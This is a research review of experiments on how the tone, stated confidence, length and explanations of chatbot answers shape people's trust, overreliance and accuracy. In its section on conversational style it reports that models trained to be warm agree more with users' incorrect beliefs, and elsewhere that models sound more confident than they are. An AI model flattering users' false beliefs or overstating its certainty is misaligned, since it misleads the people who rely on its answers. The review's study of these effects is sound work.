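Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closest to changing tone alone. For 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, they had OpenAI's GPT-4V write step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning sound and put an error into the rest: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Separately, they edited the words that express certainty. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the confident version used "definitely" and "it is evident that", and the neutral version kept the original wording. They also checked that the edits had not changed the length.

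Each of 800 crowd workers read one explanation. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

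A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but hardly changed their agreement or trust. Hedging weakens what a sentence claims, but that probably doesn't explain the difference in error reports. "This might offend her" is harder to get wrong than "this will definitely offend her", so people should have reported fewer errors in the hedged versions.

The small differences in trust may be consistent with the larger difference in error reports. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who noticed the error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, and those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. If noticing an error lowers trust by about 1.1 points, then a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of people who notice should raise average trust by only about 0.1. The observed difference between the confident and hedged versions was 0.14, with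 a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4. The experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny, but it may only have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. People reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. The average for the flawed explanations is about 58%, well above the 46% average across the three tones, so the tone figures probably include the sound explanations too. However, the effect of tone was largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest errors to spot, and this supports Park and colleagues' conclusion.

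Content affected trust much more than tone did. Average trust fell from 3.23 for sound reasoning to 2.86 with a missing step, 2.33 with a contradiction and 2.22 with an invented detail. But participants answered a question about errors first, which prompted them to look for errors. Chatbots don't give that prompt, so people who skim their answers may respond more to tone and less to content.

Missing steps are especially concerning because they are common. When GPT-5.2 checked reasoning that six models wrote about similar scenarios, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. The same models used words of strong certainty in about 35% to 50% of their outputs and hedges in 24% to 48%, so their ordinary explanations lean only somewhat toward confidence.

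### Length and stated confidence

Steyvers and colleagues found that expressed confidence had a much clearer effect on how much people believed an answer. Their 301 participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (an older Google model) or GPT-4o mini. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice exam questions, and most of the exam questions were too hard for the participants.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default, and they overestimated how often the answers were right. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 0.29, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest. It is uncertain whether the default explanations caused the overestimation, because no group saw the answers without an explanation.

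In the second experiment, another 179 people saw a model's explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. The explanations were long, short, or only a statement of confidence with no reasons. People's confidence in the answer rose with each step up in the confidence of the wording. The data were over 100 times more likely if the wording mattered than if it did not (Bayes factors above 100).

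People were also more confident after a short explanation than after a bare statement of confidence (Bayes factor above 100), and more confident still after a long one (Bayes factor 25). But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (average AUC 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57). The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, which means the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference.

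Both AUCs are below the 0.59 to 0.60 that people achieved with default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the phrases regardless of how sure the model was. "I am sure" therefore gave readers no information about whether the answer was right. Believing it was still reasonable, because a speaker's stated confidence is normally evidence that an answer is right, unlike a smooth sentence or a long paragraph.

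The content varied somewhat between versions because the models wrote each one afresh, and a request to sound unsure could change the reasons they gave. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. The long "not sure" version includes the suggestion that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together. In the short "sure" version, the reason given is that velocity is conserved in collisions, when the conserved quantity is momentum. Only the bare statements, which contain no reasons, avoid this problem.

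Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments where the explanation said "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was middling and "sure" when it was high. In this subset, people's calibration error was lower than with default explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed for all three models. The evidence for better discrimination was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and moderate for PaLM 2.

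Linking the phrases to the model's internal confidence was almost certain to make people's judgments match its accuracy more closely, because people believed the phrases and the model's confidence was a fair guide to whether it was right. The simulation is less informative about how people would treat a chatbot that always hedged honestly, because everyone in the experiment saw phrases that were often misleading. With a consistently honest chatbot, people might learn to rely on the phrases more, or stop noticing them after the first few dozen.

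Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, which they answered after seeing the model's answer. Participants followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert, but these participants had only their own knowledge to rely on.

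Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than they are. First, developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people prefer long, detailed ones. Second, a model that has given an answer may then produce whatever text best fits it, much as people emphasize the merits of an option after choosing it. If the second suggestion is right, explanations written after the answer should tend to sound confident even when the model was almost as likely to give a different answer.

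Expressed confidence strongly affected people's judgments in the study by Steyvers and colleagues but barely affected trust in the study by Park and colleagues. Three differences may explain this. First, "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" directly describes confidence in the answer, while "perhaps" in the middle of an argument is easy to skip. Second, people who cannot answer an exam question have little else to go on, but most people have their own view of whether some behavior is acceptable. Third, Steyvers's participants saw confident and hesitant versions side by side over 40 questions, while Park's participants each saw one. If wording works partly by contrast, as repetition seems to, a study that shows each person a single tone will find a smaller effect.

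### Conversational style

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether people believe false health information more readily when a chatbot is more conversational. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent the chatbot one question from a list, and it replied with misinformation in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants found the information more credible when the style was more conversational. McVerry does not report the size of this difference, so it is hard to say how much it matters in practice.

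Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the "negative machine heuristic," their term for the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style seems to keep this assumption from coming to mind. If so, the style works by making the chatbot seem more human, and the text's readability may matter little. The experiment randomized the style but not people's assumptions about machines, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

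The experiment used only false replies, so it cannot show whether a conversational style raises belief in good health advice just as much. Even if it does, raising belief in bad advice about cancer treatment is harmful.

Participants also saw either a small warning icon, a button they could click to verify the reply, a button they had to click before continuing, or none of these. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. They may have been suspicious already, so comparing them with people who did not click probably exaggerates the effect of checking.

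*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Whether they used the tools depended mainly on the person, since some always checked and others never did. The average effect of tone may therefore combine a large effect on people who never check with almost none on people who always do.

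In real products, a warmer tone may come with worse content. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims, and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs. An experiment that holds the content fixed doesn't capture this difference in accuracy. If warmth is a sign of more errors, readers who trust warm answers more are adjusting their trust in the wrong direction.

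### Is fluency the cause?

Few of these experiments changed fluency, meaning grammar, flow and structure. Park and colleagues tested certainty, which differs from fluency because a sentence can be equally grammatical with "perhaps" or "definitely". Steyvers and colleagues tested stated confidence and length, and Liao and Sundar tested conversational style.

In a study at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Because the chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, the result does not show how much eloquence alone raised the ratings. It may have raised them a lot and made up for a heavy penalty for the errors. Or most users may not have noticed the errors, in which case a slight preference for eloquence would be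 enough to produce equal ratings. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to compare the two styles when both chatbots are right and again when both are wrong.

Even that comparison would not isolate fluency. A curt reply is usually shorter than an eloquent one, sounds colder, and looks as if less work went into it, and any of these differences could lower its rating. An experiment could reduce fluency while leaving the length and facts nearly unchanged by scrambling the order of the sentences in an eloquent reply or adding grammatical slips. But the slips might also look careless, and readers could reasonably suspect that the facts are wrong too.

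The effect of length is just as hard to isolate, because a long explanation usually contains more reasons than a short one, and readers may see its length as a sign of effort or expertise. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who gave students three or nine arguments for introducing a new exam. Nine arguments persuaded students more than three when the exam would not affect them, even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them, the quality of the arguments mattered more, and adding weak ones did not help. Steyvers and colleagues paid their participants a flat $5 or $8, so those participants resembled the students whom the exam would not affect. Length may have a smaller effect on a patient reading about their own treatment.

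Steyvers and colleagues also cite a 2006 paper by Daniel Oppenheimer in support of their finding on length, but Oppenheimer found that needlessly long words made writers seem less intelligent, apparently because they made the text harder to read. Longer text can therefore be less fluent. A raw reasoning trace, for example, is long and looks laborious but is hard to read. If people trust it more than a short summary, this is more likely because it seems to have taken effort than because it is easy to read.

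A padded placebo would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content. For the integral, researchers could stretch a three-line explanation to half a page by restating the question, defining familiar terms and announcing each step before taking it.

### When confident wording backfires

Confident wording can raise trust, but it can also lower it. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes an experiment with 24 people, who rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source after reading them. But some became skeptical when the chatbot sounded overly confident, especially when it could not back up what it said. One participant said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." Others found "I'm not sure" honest. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are, but it shows how average trust could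 rise even as some readers trust the chatbot less.

Participants could also see Google's top search result. Many used it to check the chatbot, and they often trusted the search result more than the chatbot even when both gave the same answer. People evidently judge the source as well as the wording, and a confident tone may have less effect when a more trusted source is on the same screen.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people completing a difficult quiz with a chatbot were less susceptible to its false answers when it was polite. This seems to conflict with the findings on warm and conversational chatbots. One possible reason is that polite speakers often soften their claims, which may make it easier to disagree with them, whereas a chatty chatbot can sound completely certain. If so, experiments on "friendly" chatbots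 may be testing two things with opposite effects, and their results will depend on how much the friendly version hedges.

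## Does adding an explanation make people more accurate, or only more willing to agree?

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved people's decisions. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people who saw a prediction with an explanation did better than people without AI, but no better than people who saw only the prediction. Before chatbots were common, explanations were mostly highlighted words or lists of influential features. Language models write whole arguments, which could be more informative, more persuasive, or both.

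### What the AI's answer does before anyone explains it

An explanation comes with an answer, and the answer alone can change what people believe. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some participants could get advice from a language model, but all could decline to answer. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

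In the third experiment, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People declined to answer 17% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with it. Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with AI asked for advice slightly less often than people without this incentive and got more answers right (17%), but their average confidence was still 73.5, compared with 37.7 for those with the incentive and no AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and again almost nobody declined to answer.

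These experiments compared AI advice with no AI, so they can't show what an explanation adds to an answer. They do show why the choice of comparison group matters. If a study gave one group an answer with an explanation and another group nothing, confidence would probably rise a lot in the first group, and researchers might attribute to the explanation an effect that the answer alone would have had. The size of the harm is also specific to the questions used, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models often answered most of them correctly.

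### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot answers with and without explanations. Its 308 participants answered factual questions that most people get wrong, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" (The true share is about half.) For each question, they saw a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The response was either right or wrong, with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so the same people provided every comparison.

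The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so every explanation was post-hoc. For the versions without an explanation, they deleted the explanation and kept the opening sentence, so the answer stayed the same.

The acceptance rates in the table come from Kim and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from those rates. As before, d′ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a more negative c means they are more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong.

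| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible than the right one.

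Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Averaged over the conditions with and without sources, acceptance rose by about 9 points for right answers (95% interval 4 to 14) and about 7 points for wrong ones (2 to 11). Kim and colleagues also report a significant interaction for accuracy, with explanations raising it when Theta was right and lowering it when Theta was wrong. A general increase in agreement would produce this pattern even if people responded the same way to good and bad explanations, since agreeing with a wrong answer makes a person wrong. The corresponding interaction for agreement itself was not among the significant results.

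People also rated the explanations about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the quality of Theta's justification, when it cited no sources, at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations raised participants' confidence in their own final answer by 0.71 points when Theta's answer was right and by 0.55 when it was wrong. They also reduced curiosity. Without an explanation, 65% of participants who saw a wrong answer wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, but with one only 28% did. In ordinary use, some of those missing questions might have exposed the error.

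Adding sources to a bare answer, by contrast, lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points (3 to 17) and raised acceptance of right ones by 6 (−1 to 13). The increase for right answers could be chance, but the difference between the two effects is well supported (p = .002). When participants had sources, adding an explanation undid much of the benefit by raising acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

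Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who did not. The links may explain only part of this difference, because more careful people may click more. Even after clicking, most people still went along with the wrong answer. Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. The links in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but in an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, one participant's confidence fell when some links did not open or had no relevant information.

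People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one (p = .002). With no explanation, they accepted about 73%.

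The researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, so the comparison is between three particular questions and nine others, and people may have known more about those three. If the contradictions caused the difference, though, the 7-point average rise in overreliance understates the effect of a consistent explanation, which was about 10 points. A model that contradicts itself less often, but is still sometimes wrong, would then give readers fewer chances to notice its errors. Even with contradictory explanations, such as the one with the Brazil numbers, seven in ten people still agreed with the wrong answer.

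### Does a more persuasive explanation do more?

If explanations work by persuading, stronger rhetoric should produce more agreement. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people and two prediction tasks in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In one task, participants saw a table of facts about an adult, such as age and education, and judged whether they earned above a certain amount. In the other, they judged whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

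One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each combination of task and condition had 40 people. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, but the extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so it differed in more than the strength of its argument.

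Marusich and colleagues registered three predictions before collecting data: more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, increase how often people followed the AI, and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. The confirmatory tests gave these results:

- Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions (p = .44).
- Reliance did differ (p = .03). People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = .03). The rise for the somewhat persuasive version fell short of significance (p < .09), and reliance tapered off with the extreme version.
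- The type of explanation had no clear effect on how closely confidence tracked accuracy.

The plainest explanation produced the clearest rise in agreement. The researchers suggest people may have found the extreme version unconvincing, which would fit the skepticism some people in the Aalborg study felt toward an overly assertive chatbot. Feedback may also have contributed, because participants who had just learned that a glowing argument was wrong had a reason to discount the next one. Few chatbot users are corrected so promptly.

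It is puzzling that people relied on the AI more without becoming more accurate. When an AI is right 70% of the time, following it more often should improve accuracy, even if people do so blindly. If agreement rose by 5 points for right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy would rise by 2 points (70% of 5, minus 30% of 5). Marusich and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, but with explanations, the extra agreement was mostly with wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. However, this analysis was exploratory and done after they had seen the main results, and a 2-point gain would have been hard to detect anyway.

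Two other exploratory results suggest that persuasive explanations have drawbacks. People took longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation (p = .03), although times varied greatly from person to person. In the two persuasive conditions, 23% of people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% in the other two conditions. That difference was not significant, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favor of the persuasive explanations to 17 points against them.

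The explanations in this study could add little because they were based on the same facts about the student that participants could already see. In the study by Kim and colleagues, however, an explanation could include new facts, such as the population of Brazil, which attentive readers could use to reject the answer.

### Screening real proposals

People in online experiments may read carelessly because little is at stake. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organization that runs competitions for social-impact projects. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community decided which of 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition should go on to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written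 rationale.

Screeners with AI assistance were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than screeners without it. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on an objective criterion. When the reason for rejection was subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often with a rationale than without one. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. A subjective claim, such as that a proposal is unoriginal, is harder to check against the proposal than a factual one, so screeners may accept it because the rationale is well written.

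The effect on decision quality is less certain, and the accounts of it have changed. A later conference paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reported that screeners made better decisions in both AI conditions than without AI, but that the rationales brought no improvement over the bare recommendations. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a revised version reported that only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and that the rationales substantially increased the number of good proposals that screeners wrongly rejected. "Good" here means that an independent expert panel thought the proposal should advance, since nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

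Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the revised version, reports that screeners agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for those who never saw its recommendations. The rationales led people to reject more good proposals, but also to advance fewer weak ones. Most of the agreement, then, came from the recommendation, and the rationale mainly raised people's threshold for advancing a proposal. That's probably a bad change at this stage of a competition, because reviewers can still reject a weak proposal in the next round but can't recover a good one that has been rejected.

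Wright introduces the study as evidence that explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. The increase in wrong rejections supports that for one kind of error, but the results for overall quality are weaker than they sound. If recommendations alone beat working without AI and recommendations with rationales do not, the two may still differ only slightly, with one just above the threshold for statistical significance and the other just below it. A direct comparison is needed, and the one in the conference paper showed no improvement from rationales, which is a weaker finding than showing that they made decisions worse.

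### Diagnosis

Results from medical studies are more mixed. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. Explanations from a language model increased the AI's influence on lay people, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% with only the prediction. Their confidence often rose either way.

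Physicians improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not significant. But the explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. This is useful because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order another test, and a study that measured only accuracy would miss this benefit.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) also found a gain in accuracy. They gave physicians, some of them radiologists, written cases with a diagnosis suggested by a language model, and varied the format of the explanation. Physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the model's standard output without an explanation (p = .040), and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. These figures imply that physicians who saw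 the list were about 2.5% less accurate than those who saw no explanation, so a study that tested only the list would have found no benefit. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

### "No gain detected" and "no gain"

Several of these studies found no significant improvement in accuracy. To conclude that explanations don't help, researchers would also need a confidence interval that excludes any improvement large enough to matter.

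In the data from Kim and colleagues, people were right 48.6% of the time without explanations and 49.6% with them, averaged across the conditions with and without sources. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +4 points. So on these questions the study practically rules out a gain of 5 points, but not one of 3.

Even that conclusion holds only for an AI that is wrong half the time. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, and the rates at which people accepted its right and wrong answers had stayed the same, explanations would have raised their accuracy from 66% to 73%, only because they would have agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

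Measuring discrimination (d′) separately from willingness to accept (c) avoids this problem. With explanations, c fell by 0.24 on average (interval 0.14 to 0.35), so people clearly became more willing to agree. d′ rose by 0.06 (interval −0.16 to 0.28), so people may have become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or moderately better. An increase of 0.28 would add about 5 or 6 points of accuracy for someone near chance, which many users would want. The exam study by Palod and colleagues had far fewer judgments, so its results are consistent with an even wider range of effects.

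These intervals reflect chance variation among judgments, but the study used only 12 questions. A different set might have explanations with more useful facts or fewer contradictions, and so give a different result.

Marusich and colleagues show their intervals in charts, but the design allows a rough estimate of their precision. With 80 people per condition, the margin of error for a difference between any two conditions is about 0.3 standard deviations, or about 3 percentage points of accuracy if most of the variation between people comes from chance over their 20 decisions. The experiment would then have missed a true gain of 3 points about half the time. Their claim that explanations brought no "meaningful" benefit is therefore reasonable if "meaningful" means 10 points, but the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of 3.

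The medical results are less precise. The p-value that Spitzer and colleagues report for the 7.2% gain implies an interval from just above zero to about 14%, so the true benefit could be trivial or large. In the skin study, physicians' improvement was 8.1% smaller with explanations than with predictions alone. That difference was not significant, so its interval must include zero. If the interval is symmetrical, it also includes a disadvantage of 16%, so the explanations could have had no effect or done serious harm.

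Narrowing the margin of error in the study by Kim and colleagues from about 3.4 points to 2 would take around 870 participants instead of 308. They paid each participant $3.75, so the larger sample would be affordable, but finding several hundred physicians would be much harder.

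## When do explanations help people catch a wrong answer?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader could test ChatGPT's claim by dividing one of its population figures for Brazil and South America by the other, which is much less work than looking up the population of every country on the continent. The consistent explanations contained nothing as easy to test.

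### Checking an answer and solving the problem

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They proposed this theory to explain why experiments on AI advice had produced such inconclusive results. Spelling out the AI's reasoning isn't enough, because a reader can follow every step and still not know whether the answer is right.

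This saves the reader effort only if checking the answer is also easier than solving the problem. The half page of working for answer B ends with −1 as the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2. But x sin x is never negative between those limits, so its integral can't be negative. Someone who remembers what a sine curve looks like can see this in under a minute without knowing how to integrate by parts.

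Fok and Weld add that in most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. Readers can't tell from a paragraph about a student's age and study habits whether the student passed a course. This may be why explanations had so little effect in the prediction tasks that Marusich and colleagues used.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the cost of checking directly. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, and paying people more for correct answers reduced it too. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Roughly, checking is worthwhile when

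chance the answer is wrong × chance the check exposes the error × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

Participants in the exam study by Palod and colleagues earned about 15 cents a minute, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, and half the answers they saw were wrong. If reading carefully helped them catch 60% of the errors, it would earn them an extra 0.5 × 0.6 × 25 = 7.5 cents per answer, about what they earned in 30 seconds. If the model were right 90% of the time, careful reading would earn them only 1.5 cents per answer, or six seconds' pay. So as models improve, people have less reason to check each answer carefully, unless the stakes are high, and they become more likely to miss the errors that remain.

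The theory can become circular, since whenever an explanation helps, one can say that it must have allowed verification. The maze studies avoid this by fixing the difficulty of checking in advance, but few chatbot experiments do. The claim that explanations help only when they allow verification also seems too strong. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The wording gave them nothing to verify, but it indicated which answers were more likely to be wrong.

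Fok and Weld also distinguish between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. If a patient accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI that is nearly always right, the decision counts as overreliance when graded by outcome but is sensible when graded by strategy.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, and explanations were far more useful in the third than in the first two. The first two used visual puzzles, in which the solver picks the missing panel that completes the pattern in a 3 × 3 grid of shapes. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test.

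In the first experiment, 27 people solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation (p = .010). These averages combine text explanations and heat maps of the image, half of each, so they don't show the effect of fluent text alone. The experiment also had no control group that took a third look without an explanation.

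The second experiment randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. Each person solved ten puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI, which was right on six of the ten. People without AI got 24.6% right. With only the AI's answer they got 53.5%, with a heat map 55.0%, and with a written explanation 57.0%. The last group saw the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options, and got 60.5%.

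The third experiment had 80 people in four groups of 20, again with ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly. The table shows only the results for which Cohen and colleagues report all three measures. An answer is "corrected" when the AI was wrong and the person chose the right option.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | People's accuracy |
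|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected more than twice as many errors when shown probabilities as when shown explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .055). With 20 people per group, this is weak evidence of a real difference, and it should not be read as evidence that the two displays work equally well.

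Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probability group saw answers from DCNet, a neural network. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group, so that each model got six out of ten right. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot, or its puzzles easier to solve.

Explanations of these puzzles brought no detectable gain in accuracy. The first version of the paper went beyond this evidence, claiming that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors." It also took its title from the "persuasion paradox", the idea that fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably raising accuracy. Cohen and colleagues dropped both the claim and the title when they revised the paper.

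People could have gained more from the probabilities than they did. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate a simple rule would have been if it accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, 9 points higher than the same people achieved when they decided for themselves how to use the probabilities.

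On the LSAT questions, explanations helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. People with explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI alone, and such an improvement over the AI is rare in this research. They accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, so they accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong ones. These rates imply a d′ of at least 1.17, about twice the highest value in the exam study (0.57).

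Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for the group differences in accuracy and in corrected errors. Two different measures are very unlikely to produce the same value, so at least one is probably a mistake. The 24-point gain in accuracy over the answer alone is still large enough to be convincing. The 20-point gain in corrected errors is based on 80 judgments per group, so its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 35 points, and would be wider if some people are generally better at spotting errors.

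Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped much more on the LSAT questions than on the puzzles because written explanations suit written problems. Readers can compare an LSAT explanation directly with the passage, but with a puzzle explanation they have to turn sentences about shapes back into shapes. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check.

But explanations don't always help, even on written problems. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found no gain from explanations on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that study. In their study, accuracy was 7 points higher with these explanations than with the answer alone, with an interval from about −3 to 17.

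The AI explanations on the LSAT questions may have been better because they came from ChatGPT-5, a newer model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They may also have been less one-sided, because the prompt asked for a short note on each of the four options. If the note on C made C sound right when the model had chosen B, a reader could notice. LSAT answers are also easier to correct by luck, since someone who rejects a wrong AI answer and guesses has a one in three chance of being right, compared with one in seven on the puzzles. Luck would not explain the gain over other LSAT groups, but it makes the two tasks hard to compare.

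Showing the model's probabilities did not help people catch wrong answers on the LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right, so a high probability was weak evidence that the answer was correct. DCNet's probabilities on the puzzles tracked its accuracy more closely.

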